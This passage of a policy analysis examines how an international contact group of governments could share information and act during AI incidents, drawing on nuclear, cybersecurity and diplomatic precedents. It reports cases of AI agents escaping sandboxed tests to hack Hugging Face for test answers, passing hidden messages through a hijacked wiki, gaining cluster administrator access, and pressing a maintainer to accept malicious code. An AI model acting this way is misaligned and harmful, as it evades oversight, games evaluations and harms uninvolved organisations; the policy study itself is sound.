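The company where an incident happens has the most to lose by reporting it. Thirty-six experts who met in London in December 2025 discussed why firms stay silent, and The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* lists reputational damage, legal liability and attention from regulators among the reasons. Contracts typically stop a developer and the businesses that use its model from seeing each other's data, so neither can trace a failure from one to the other. Firms also worry that sharing safety information could break antitrust law. A useful report of an escape would also describe what an unreleased model can do and how the company isolates its tests, which is information that competitors want.

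The company's home government may not be free to pass a report on to other governments. Under California's SB 53, reports of serious incidents go to the state's emergency office. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, a legal database, officials may forward them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and national security. The list does not include foreign governments. EU law is more flexible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites a clause of the AI Act that allows sharing with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

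If an intelligence service makes the discovery, the obstacle is classification. A warning based on an intercepted call may reveal that someone was listening. Services that share secrets also usually forbid the recipient to pass them on without permission, so a government might know that a third country was in danger and be unable to warn it. A government can leave out the source and send only the conclusion, but then the recipient cannot check it.

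Governments also keep quiet to avoid helping a rival or to protect an advantage. WannaCry exploited a software flaw that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had known about and used for spying, until someone stole its tool and published it. Finally, a government that admits an escaped agent came from one of its own companies can expect demands for compensation, and perhaps an accusation that the escape was deliberate.

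### Eight weeks inside one company

Something close to scenario A, the escaped agents, happened in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, on computers that were supposed to have no internet access. The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows how slowly knowledge of warning signs spread inside the company. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand the significance of those signs, and the tests resumed after repairs. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems between 10 and 13 July.

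Hugging Face noticed the break-in that week, reported it to the police and published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company could tell that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose. On 19 July an alarm went off at OpenAI, and the next day its staff linked it to the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it announced that its own models were responsible (OpenAI, 2026).

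Foreign officials without a private source could have followed all this in the news. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), a 20 July entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, did not name the attacker. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) identified OpenAI's models as the attacker a day later.

OpenAI went public about a day after it understood what had happened. Most of the delay, nearly eight weeks, was inside the company, where no contact group could have shortened it. But a group might have saved a few days in July. Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, and OpenAI had the matching records without knowing it. If Hugging Face had been able to send the main signs of the attack to every frontier developer on 16 July, OpenAI could have looked for a match three days before its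 own alarm. OpenAI's agents were still active in those days, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

The law did little to speed up disclosure. A state official testified in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Most of that law's categories require actual harm, and Arnold and Llerena explain that the one exception is hard to apply to this case. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU's AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The law firm HSF Kramer points out in *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) that the victim had the same duties as in any other break-in. The clearest legal duty to report therefore fell on the victim, which did not know the cause.

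OpenAI then let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. But according to Mission Local, the groups agreed to cover only 18 days and to leave out how well the company had responded. Even an honest voluntary account can omit what other governments would most want to see.

A second case did cross a border. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, weeks after its leaders learned of it, and later reported it to the European Commission, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when the report arrived. The EU's code of practice gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm, but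 it has no obvious deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without hurting anyone. OpenAI said it was working with dozens of government agencies around the world, according to PYMNTS, so some governments may know more than the public.

### When a government makes the discovery

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident a week after OpenAI's announcement, while testing seven models on a hacking exercise with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted against real people or organisations in ten of the 122 attempts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and pressed the volunteer in charge to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

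AISI's security staff noticed strange traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the tests within about an hour. They told GitHub, the American platform that hosted the project, and worked with it to warn the users involved. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported on AISI's public account on 6 August. AISI followed with a longer investigation in October.

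The institute took nine days at most to publish, even though publishing meant admitting that it had left internet access open and had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It had no shareholders or competitors to worry about, which probably helped. Its account doesn't mention notifying another government, though GitHub and both developers are American. That seems reasonable, because GitHub could do anything a foreign ministry could have done, and do it faster. If the malicious code had got into the project, users in many countries would have needed the same warning at the same time, and a contact group would have been more useful.

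Governments also start with unequal knowledge. In May the EU's AI Office had still not obtained access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. By July the UK was testing Mythos 5 with its filters off. In a crisis involving that model, a group that included the UK and the EU would have one member that knew the system well and another that had never used it.

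### The outages that were not an attack

After a series of outages in November 2026, the difficulty was to show that AI had not caused them. Microsoft's email service failed on 11 November. Two days later a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the US for more than four hours. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and Apple and the NSA had outages the next day. Walker (2026) reported in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that many people online blamed AI agents. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, suggested that AI systems that write and change code could be contributing.

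On 18 November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the FBI's deputy director told a congressional hearing that they had no sign of an attack, according to Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*. The White House repeated this the same day in *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026). No evidence has contradicted them. Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix and ruled out AI. The NSA's trouble was indirectly linked to AI, according to Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. AI had helped to find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and Clayton said some of the agency's systems did not restart properly after staff installed the patches.

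Each organisation knew the cause of its own failure and announced it to the public, but nobody independent checked these explanations. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the federal board that used to investigate major cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025, so the organisations have largely investigated themselves.

A foreign government that wanted to know whether its own banks were next had little to rely on but these statements. The proof would be in the records of a bank and a spy agency, and neither would send those abroad. A week after the hearing, Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported that hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system and that an anonymous source had confirmed the breach. The breach had no known connection to the outages, but it would have reminded foreign officials that governments don't announce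 every attack.

Some evidence is reassuring, and members would lose nothing by sharing it. Walker found that Americans filed nearly 6 million reports of online problems in the week to 16 November, the most in a year, yet the previous 30 days had seen only three major outages, compared with a typical five. Members of a contact group could exchange figures like these within hours, along with each operator's first explanation. In scenario C, where a widely used AI provider fails, that might be enough to stop members from mistakenly preparing for an attack.

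### Accident or attack?

Hugging Face had thousands of records of the intrusion but could not tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model or an open-weight one until the developer identified the model. If the developer were Chinese and the victim an American power company, officials in Washington would see an AI agent attacking the grid from rented computers, perhaps for weeks before the developer noticed. If Beijing then said the attack was an accident, the officials would have to decide whether to believe it.

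Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing warns in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that governments may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack, and that one could retaliate for an accident. Xiao would start by naming emergency contact points in each government, which could later grow into a fuller US–China alert system.

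A government that reports an escaped agent before anyone has traced it gives good evidence that the escape was an accident, because attackers rarely warn their victims. The same report is much weaker evidence two weeks later, after the victim has found the culprit. An attacker could exploit this by falsely reporting an accident early, but it would also be giving the victim the list of accounts needed to stop the attack.

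### What Chernobyl changed

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told no other government, and neighbouring countries lost time they could have used to keep cows off contaminated grass and warn parents about milk. Two days later a worker set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Swedes found nothing wrong with their own reactors and concluded from the wind and the mix of radioactive particles that a Soviet reactor had failed. Soviet officials denied it at first. That evening, nearly three days after the explosion, Moscow television broadcast a few sentences about an accident.

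Governments agreed on a remedy within five months. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, had issued voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before, and experts drafted a treaty in about four weeks that summer. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident opened for signature on 26 September 1986, and the Soviet Union signed that day.

The duty applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or probably will, and the material may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The state concerned must then:

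- notify the countries that may be affected, and the IAEA, "forthwith", giving the nature, time and exact place of the accident;
- promptly send what it knows about the presumed cause, the likely course of events, the size of the release, the weather and any protective measures;
- keep this information up to date and answer requests for more;
- maintain a contact point that is available around the clock.

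Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a government must report an accident even if no one has been hurt yet, and it can give a presumed cause. It can mark what it sends as confidential. The convention has no penalty for failing to report and leaves compensation to other law, which made it easier to sign but also easier to ignore. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident.

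An AI version could copy most of this list, but it would be harder to enforce informally. A government that hides a reactor accident can expect its neighbours to detect the fallout within days, as Sweden did. In July, Hugging Face was in Sweden's position, but its evidence did not point to any particular country or company. Governments also usually know quickly when one of their reactors explodes, whereas a developer may know about an escape long before its government does. An AI rule would therefore need a matching duty on companies to tell their governments. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could send a simple notice first and the details later if a full report would interfere with the repair work.

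### How computer emergency teams do it

Technicians have exchanged warnings across hostile borders since the late 1980s. After a self-copying program crippled much of the early internet in 1988, the US government paid for a computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, and most countries now have their own national team. In 1990 the teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a worldwide association that now has hundreds of members. Teams from China, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea take part in the same annual drill through a regional network for Asia and the Pacific.

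In a typical exchange, the Japanese team sees an attack coming from infected computers in China and sends its Chinese counterpart their addresses and the times of the attack. The Chinese team asks the network operators to clean up the machines. Neither team has to say who was behind the attack. The sender labels each message with a colour: red for the named recipients only, amber for their organisations and clients who need to know, green for the wider community of defenders, and clear for anyone. In 2015 a UN group of experts that included Americans, Chinese and Russians agreed that states should not attack one another's emergency teams or use their own to attack others.

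The arrangement works because it focuses on machines rather than on who is responsible, and because each side wants the other's help next time. Politics can still interfere, as when FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Warnings can also turn into accusations. Xiao describes how China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using it.

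These teams could already do much of the work needed in the first hours of scenario B, the AI-driven attack on power and water. They could also handle the list of rented accounts in scenario A, which is the same kind of message as a list of infected computers. A contact group would do better to use these teams than to build its own network.

### What members could safely share

| Information | Example | Who should get it |
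|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Which services have failed, where and since when | All members |
| Indicators | Accounts, addresses and files that the attacker has used | All members, but not the public at first |
| Countermeasures | Which accounts to suspend, which passwords to change | All members |
| Full logs | Every action the agent took | Investigators, after removing passwords and working attack methods |
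| Vulnerabilities | An unrepaired flaw that the agent used | The company that can repair it |
| Intelligence sources | How an agency learned of the attack | Nobody; members get the conclusion and how sure the agency is |
| Model weights | The escaped model itself | Nobody |

The top three rows are enough for most of the urgent work, such as suspending accounts. OpenAI followed the vulnerability rule in July, when it told the software's maker about the flaws its agents had used. Flaws would be especially hard to share in a group that includes both Americans and Chinese. Chinese rules require companies to report newly found flaws to the government within 48 hours, and American officials suspect that Chinese spies read the reports.

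Even the safe rows carry some risk. Google warned in November that criminals were using AI to study security repairs and identify the flaws being fixed, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, so a countermeasure can reveal a vulnerability. Escaped agents with internet access could also read a published list of their own accounts and move elsewhere. Members would have to act on indicators before publishing them.

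Some help requires no information sharing. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the material. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, so no passwords or attack data left Hugging Face. Xiao cites this as a sign of how much international cooperation matters, but Hugging Face could use the model without telling anyone in China about the attack.

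### What a small group makes easier

Members share more when they know who will read the message. A group of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of governments that must trust each other, which is 15 pairs for six members, 300 for 25 and 1,653 for 58. A leak is also easier to trace among six. A small core could therefore exchange presumed causes and early suspicions, while the wider group of countries with data centres received only indicators and countermeasures.

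Keeping the group small doesn't stop rivals from withholding information. If the six included the US and China, the Americans would probably tell the British, Japanese and Europeans more than they told the whole group. That is tolerable as long as everyone still gets the basic warning, but dangerous in scenario B, where the suspect might notice that the others had stopped talking.

Governments can do some of the work in advance by signing the confidentiality agreements that EU law requires and settling on the colour labels. In their Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend linking AI security institutes so that experts in different countries can quickly agree on a first account of what happened. The Future Society's experts suggested that trusted intermediaries collect incident reports from companies and pass them on without names, as similar bodies already do in cybersecurity.

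Regular exercises would build some trust, but members risk nothing by being candid in them. Sharing information about real but minor incidents would prepare them better. Gomez and colleagues note that aviation does this under rules that require investigators to study near misses without assigning blame. AI companies have so far had mixed encouragement to disclose incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta published incidents of their own, which suggests that admitting a failure gets easier once someone else has done it. But California's attorney general also opened an investigation into OpenAI, which has probably made other companies' lawyers more wary of disclosure.

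A contact group could ask each member to report one real incident to the others every quarter, however small, with its cause and the date the government first heard of it. The dates would show which governments hear from their companies within a day and which find out from the newspapers. Members could then judge how safely they can assume nothing has happened when another member reports nothing.

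## By what authority would a contact group act?

Once the members of a contact group know what is happening, somebody has to give orders. The group itself can't, because it has no legal authority, which is the right to give orders under a law that courts and police will enforce. Companies and police forces have no duty to obey it. The group has to earn legitimacy, which means that others accept its decisions as right and go along with them even when nobody could force them to.

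Scenario A, the escaped agents, would require some of each. If copies are running in a Malaysian data centre, only Malaysian officials can order its owner to shut them down. They will do that at the request of six foreign governments only if they think those governments have some right to ask.

### Borrowing the Security Council's approval

Prantl (2005), in *Informal Groups of States and the UN Security Council*, describes a growing division of labour in which informal groups tend to solve crises and the Security Council approves the solutions on behalf of the world's states. Informal groups give states what he calls exit, an escape from the constraints of the Council, and voice, a say for states with a stake in the conflict. The Balkan group, for example, gave a say to Germany, which had no permanent seat on the Council.

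The piracy group fits this account well, since the Council encouraged states to set it up in Resolution 1851 and then left them to run it. Kosovo fits less well, because the Contact Group's Western members bombed Yugoslavia without the Council's approval. In June 1999 the Council authorised the peacekeeping force and UN administration that followed, but it never endorsed the bombing.

The Contact Group on Libya is a harder test because the Council approved the use of force before the group existed. On 17 March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's troops closed in on the rebel city of Benghazi, the Council passed Resolution 1973, which let states use "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. Ten members voted for it, and Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstained. Governments meeting in London set up the group twelve days later.

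The group soon went beyond the resolution. At its first meeting, in Doha in April, it declared that Gaddafi must leave power, which the Security Council had never demanded. In Istanbul on 15 July, participants agreed to treat the rebels' National Transitional Council as Libya's legitimate governing authority. The group was giving the kind of approval that, in Prantl's account, is the Security Council's job to give.

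That approval counted mainly with governments that already agreed. Russia had refused to join and questioned the group's right to speak for anyone else. In August the United States needed the consent of the Council's sanctions committee to release $1.5 billion of Libyan money that UN sanctions had frozen. South Africa held up the request because the African Union had not recognised the rebels, and let it through only after diplomats reworded it. Most of the world accepted the new government only in September, when the General Assembly gave it Libya's seat by 114 votes to 17.

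Stretching the Council's approval for Libya probably made the next approval harder to get. In October Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria, and the Russian ambassador cited Libya as a reason. Libya's influence on the veto is hard to judge, since Syria was a Russian ally and Moscow might have vetoed the resolution anyway.

Prantl's division of labour therefore holds, but a group can claim only as much approval as the Council has given. An AI contact group might get none when it needed it, because the US and China both have a veto and either could block a resolution that reflected badly on one of its own companies. The Council can act quickly when its permanent members agree, as in 1990, when it condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened. But it would be better to ask for approval before any crisis, while nobody's company is at fault. The Council could then encourage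 states to form an AI group, as it did for piracy.

### The complaint about a directorate

Some Europeans saw the Balkan group as a *directoire*, a committee of great powers running the continent's affairs. Schwegmann reports that the Netherlands, Greece and Italy all argued that it contradicted the EU's founding treaty. The Dutch had the most serious grievance, because they had sent a relatively large share of the peacekeepers in Bosnia and feared in 1995 that the group would decide on air strikes while their soldiers were on the ground. The fear was reasonable, since Bosnian Serb forces took hundreds of peacekeepers hostage after air strikes that May, and a Dutch battalion was guarding Srebrenica when it fell in July.

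The Netherlands never got a seat in the contact group, but Italy got one by pressing the United States, and at one point threatened to keep American stealth bombers off its air bases.

The European Commission had a legal objection too. When the group endorsed sanctions over Kosovo in March 1998, the Commission thought some of them, such as the halt to export credits, were economic matters for the EU as a whole, and that EU leaders should have decided first. The group's statement was not legally binding, but the EU's largest members had already announced it publicly, which left the others little to discuss.

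The main safeguard was the members' duty to keep the other EU governments informed, which they did through the EU's network for diplomatic messages and at ministers' meetings. Schwegmann concludes that the excluded governments at least knew afterwards what the group had done, and that double-dealing by its members was therefore nearly impossible. His account of Rambouillet casts doubt on this. The British and French foreign ministers told neither Germany, which held the EU presidency, nor the EU's own negotiator about their last-minute flight to Belgrade.

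He is more convincing when he argues that the excluded governments had no way to make proposals themselves. Governments outside an AI contact group would be in an even weaker position, because no treaty would oblige its members to tell them anything.

### What one government did alone

Legal power over AI systems belongs to national governments and the EU, and one government acting alone can affect users worldwide. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to stop all foreign nationals, anywhere in the world, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

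Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) gives both sides' accounts of how serious it was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, described it as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the jailbreak had turned up a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The government published neither the order nor its reasons (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*), so outsiders had no good way to judge how serious the jailbreak was.

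The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department had often used such letters to block sales of chip technology to China, but never to restrict access to an AI model. Treating use of a model over the internet as an export was new and doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sees the model's answers but never its weights or code. One customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

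The government then eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it exempted some trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5. By 1 July it had lifted the controls on Fable 5, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the model was available worldwide again.

The legal doubts did not slow the response. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening, eleven days before anyone went to court. Sometimes a request is enough. Mayer Brown reports that another developer limited the release of its new models that month because the government asked it to. In the first hours of a crisis, a company's willingness to comply matters more than whether a judge would eventually uphold the order.

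The letter worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers under its own control. It would have had no effect on copies that had escaped to other people's machines, or on an open-weight model.

The government was also quick because it consulted so few people. Other agencies did not review the letter, and the official in charge of export controls told Congress that no such review was needed, according to S&P Global (2026). The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the order shut out allies, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and that the British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

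Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble, argues that the order should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right, since it hit American customers as well. But the motive makes little difference to a company that has lost its service, and Fortune (2026) reports that European firms were unsettled by learning that a foreign government could cut them off without warning or appeal.

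A contact group could have given Britain and the EU some notice and collected their requests for exemptions. Washington seems unlikely to have used it, though, given that it had not consulted its own agencies.

### Emergency powers in Washington, Brussels and Beijing

Congress may give the US government a clearer power. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system after a loss of control. Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill defines loss of control as a risky action that the developer did not intend. The bill was still in committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

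The bill leaves gaps because it would give companies 15 days to report an incident and would exclude incidents during structured testing and systems that the developer does not offer to others. It would probably not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face that prompted it.

In the EU, the Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and, under *Article 93* of the AI Act, "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall one. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. In September, after OpenAI's agents had caused several incidents, a Commission spokesman said that it could recall models "in extreme cases". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

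So far the office has worked at a regulator's usual pace. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and under its guidance dialogue with companies is the first choice. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other firms, while lawyers disputed whether the law covered those cases. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, thinks the office has too few staff for its job. Article 93 sets no timetable for an emergency, and a recall would remove a model only from the European market.

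China's government has broader powers and explains them less. Its Cybersecurity Law allows temporary limits on network communications in particular regions during a major security emergency, with the approval of the State Council, the country's cabinet. Even before the law existed, the authorities cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months after riots there in 2009. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cyber incidents within one hour, and other network operators within four.

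There is no public example of China using such powers against a runaway AI system, only of routine enforcement. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that the internet regulator acted against more than 2,400 websites and apps in a campaign against AI-made falsehoods, impersonation and similar content. In July, two of the largest chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, closed their personalised agents on the day new rules took effect (Ma and Zhang, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, 2026). Doubao attributed this to "product adjustment". A regulator that deals with the same companies every week could probably reach them fast in an emergency, and the companies would have much less chance than Anthropic's customer of fighting the regulator in court.

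| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main power over a model | Export-control letter to one company | Request to restrict, withdraw or recall, backed by fines | Orders from the internet regulator; limits on networks with the cabinet's approval |
| Use in an AI emergency | June 2026, obeyed within hours | None yet | None known |
| Main weakness | Doubtful legal basis, no set procedure | Slow steps, covers only the EU market | Little public explanation or chance to appeal |

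### Six governments acting at home

The American and European powers are aimed at developers, but the urgent step in scenario A is for cloud companies to suspend accounts. Many could do this under their own terms of service. But some customers on the list would turn out to be innocent, and a company that cut them off at the request of a foreign duty officer might have to defend itself in court. An order from its own government would protect it better.

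The member with the slowest legal process would therefore limit how fast the whole group could respond. Suppose five of six members can act at once, but the sixth needs a court order that takes two days. If five copies of the agent are on its territory and they double every 12 hours, there will be 80 by the time the court issues the order. That is more than the 50 copies that existed at the start in all six countries and elsewhere.

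Each member government could establish in advance which law it would use and how many hours an order would take, then try the procedure on a test account at a real cloud company. A member that found it had no suitable law would have time to pass one. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should in any case set proper standards for switching models off, and Anthropic wants the government to have the power to do so under a fair and transparent process.

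Clear laws would also make joint decisions easier to carry out. An export-control letter is an awkward way to implement one, because it works by treating the other members' citizens as a threat.

Members would still have unequal power. If the developer were American, the US government could switch off the developer's model for the whole world without legally needing anyone's consent, but it would need other members' help with copies in their data centres. A Dutch minister could offer that help, which would give the Netherlands some influence over how the copies were handled but very little over the shutdown.

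### The states outside the room

Suppose the six members decide to switch off a widely used model for two weeks because agents built on it have escaped. A group of hospitals in Kenya that uses the model to schedule patients and read scans loses it overnight. Kenya had no vote and no warning, and it may not have had any escaped agents on its territory. Everyone benefits from the decision, including the six, but Kenya bears much of the harm.

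The members could also spare themselves the effects of their decisions. When the US government eased the rule on Mythos 5 in June, the first organisations to regain access to the model were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. In Libya, too, the decisions were often made by people outside the neighbouring countries that would live with the result. The African Union's mediators had to cancel a flight there in March 2011 because the air strikes were starting.

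Contact groups are usually defended by their results. Schwegmann suggests that most European states could tolerate the Balkan group's lack of legitimacy as long as it was needed, worked well and served more than its members' own interests. But a success in an AI crisis may be invisible. The Kenyan hospitals would experience the outage but not the attack it prevented. They would have to take the six governments' word that it had prevented one, unless those governments published their evidence. Washington did not publish its evidence in June. Within a week, more than 100 American and allied cyber experts had signed an open letter against the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

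Members could report to the UN, perhaps to the Security Council or one of the newer bodies on AI. This takes little effort, and having to write down its reasons might stop a group from doing something it could not defend. A report within three days would be more useful than one at the end. But EU governments outside the Balkan group got reports about it for years and still had no say in what it did.

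Opening an outer tier to more states would give some of them a voice. But in the arrangement described earlier, states would join the wider group because they had data centres, and Kenya might have too few to matter. Italy's experience offers Kenya little encouragement, because Italy had air bases that the Americans wanted. To include countries like Kenya, the tier would have to admit states because they depend on a model, whether or not they could help to stop it.

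An expiry date would do more. If the shutdown ended after, say, seven days unless the group renewed it, members would have to justify it again once its harms were visible. The June order had no end date, so the customers it cut off could not plan. An expiry date would also stop a group from quietly extending its remit, as the Balkan group could because nobody had defined that remit. However, it would not protect a patient on the first day of a shutdown, and six determined governments could keep renewing the order.

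Together these replies justify short, reversible steps. Suspending a list of accounts for two days does outsiders almost no harm, and few governments would object to being told only afterwards. The replies are too weak to justify switching off a model that millions of people depend on, or deciding whose hospitals get it back first. None of them provides for compensation, and the six would be deciding between their own claims and other people's. The countries that depend most on the model should have a vote on the exemptions, and the group should ask for the Security Council's support within days. If a permanent member blocked that support, the others could still act under their own laws, but they should expect much of the world to call them a directorate.

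## How do contact groups fail, and which failures would AI make more likely?

A contact group can have every legal power it needs and still fail because its members want different things. Whitfield studied such groups, and the alternatives to them, in ten conflicts since 2010: Libya, Syria, Yemen, the Philippines, Colombia, Venezuela, Mozambique, Myanmar, Afghanistan and Sudan. She focused on peacemaking, so she left out the groups on Somali piracy and Ukraine, whose practical work was closer to what an AI crisis would need.

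She found several benefits. Members can combine their influence and discourage one another from starting rival efforts. Their joint statements can carry more weight than separate ones, and officials who work together for years build up knowledge that would otherwise be lost when a diplomat leaves. Governments that find it hard to deal with each other directly can sometimes do so through a group. In Mozambique, the US and China both belonged to a contact group that supported talks between the government and the opposition movement RENAMO. About 5,200 former fighters went through disarmament, and the group closed when the work was done.

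Whitfield thinks, though, that it is sometimes better not to form a group at all. Colombia's government decided against one for its negotiations with the FARC guerrillas, because a group might have made its foreign partners harder to manage. Instead, it gave a few countries specific jobs. Norway and Cuba helped with logistics and stepped in when talks stalled, while Chile and Venezuela usually attended only the end of each round. The same approach might suit scenario C, the failure of an AI provider, if only two or three countries lost the service. The provider's home government could talk to each of them.

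Whitfield's cases probably make contact groups look worse than they are. Governments often form a group because a formal body is stuck, and Biedermann and Stephen call informal groups a second-best solution for that situation. Suppose formal bodies handle 80 easy crises and 20 hard ones, while contact groups handle 20 easy ones and 80 hard ones. If both settle 70 per cent of the easy crises and 20 per cent of the hard ones, the formal bodies will succeed 60 per cent of the time and the contact groups 30 per cent, even though they are equally good at handling each kind of crisis.

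The successes need the same caution. The Mozambique group's chairman said there was "no international opposition to peace" there, so the group had an easy case. An AI group set up before any crisis would face a mix of easy and hard cases, but one that governments improvised after everything else had failed would face the hard ones.

### Members want different outcomes

In October 2015, seventeen countries, the EU and the UN met in Vienna to discuss the war in Syria. Iran and Saudi Arabia, which backed opposite sides, both attended. The participants became the International Syria Support Group. The American and Russian foreign ministers had meant to keep the group small, but it grew to 27 members.

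The main dispute was whether President Bashar al-Assad should stay in power. Russia and Iran were fighting for him, while the US, Turkey and the Gulf states supported his opponents. Their joint text, the United Nations' *Vienna Communique on Syria* (2015), says that "substantial differences remain" and makes nine points without mentioning Assad. Disagreement among members about the outcome usually shows in a joint text that leaves out the question dividing them.

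In February 2016 the group's members promised to use their influence to reduce the violence, and they set up a ceasefire task force co-chaired by the United States and Russia (Carnegie Endowment, 2016). But a ceasefire that September lasted only a week, and members meeting in New York on 22 September failed to agree on how to restore it (Al-Monitor, 2016). Russia, Turkey and Iran then began their own talks, and Western states formed a separate small group. Both camps said they were carrying out the same UN resolution.

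In scenario A, everyone would want the escaped agents stopped, so this kind of split is unlikely in the first two days. It would come when members discussed what should happen to the developer. Suppose an American developer is four months ahead of its rivals, and the other members want it to halt work on its newest model for six weeks while investigators find the cause. Its lead would shrink to about two and a half months unless its rivals halted too. Washington would then have to check that Chinese companies had really stopped, and China has refused that kind of inspection.

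A contact group on AI would probably state that work will resume "when it is safe" without saying who decides. The piracy contact group never had this problem, because no member's economy or army depended on the pirates.

### Groups compete

Sudan had four overlapping groups between the fall of its dictator in 2019 and the war that began in 2023:

- the Troika of Norway, the UK and the US, which had worked on Sudan since 2000;
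- the Friends of Sudan, a larger set of governments and organisations;
- the Quad of Saudi Arabia, the UAE, the UK and the US, which the Americans and British borrowed from their diplomacy on Yemen;
- the Trilateral Mechanism of the UN, the African Union and IGAD, an East African regional bloc.

The Trilateral Mechanism existed largely to repair a quarrel between the UN and the African Union, which the UN's envoy had not consulted before announcing a UN-led political process in January 2022. Later that year, officials from all these groups were meeting at the American ambassador's house to keep one another informed, while Egypt and South Sudan ran initiatives of their own.

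War broke out in April 2023 between Sudan's army and a rival force, the Rapid Support Forces, and more mediators got involved. The clearest sign of having too many mediators is a meeting held just to coordinate them, and one in July 2024 drew 32 participants.

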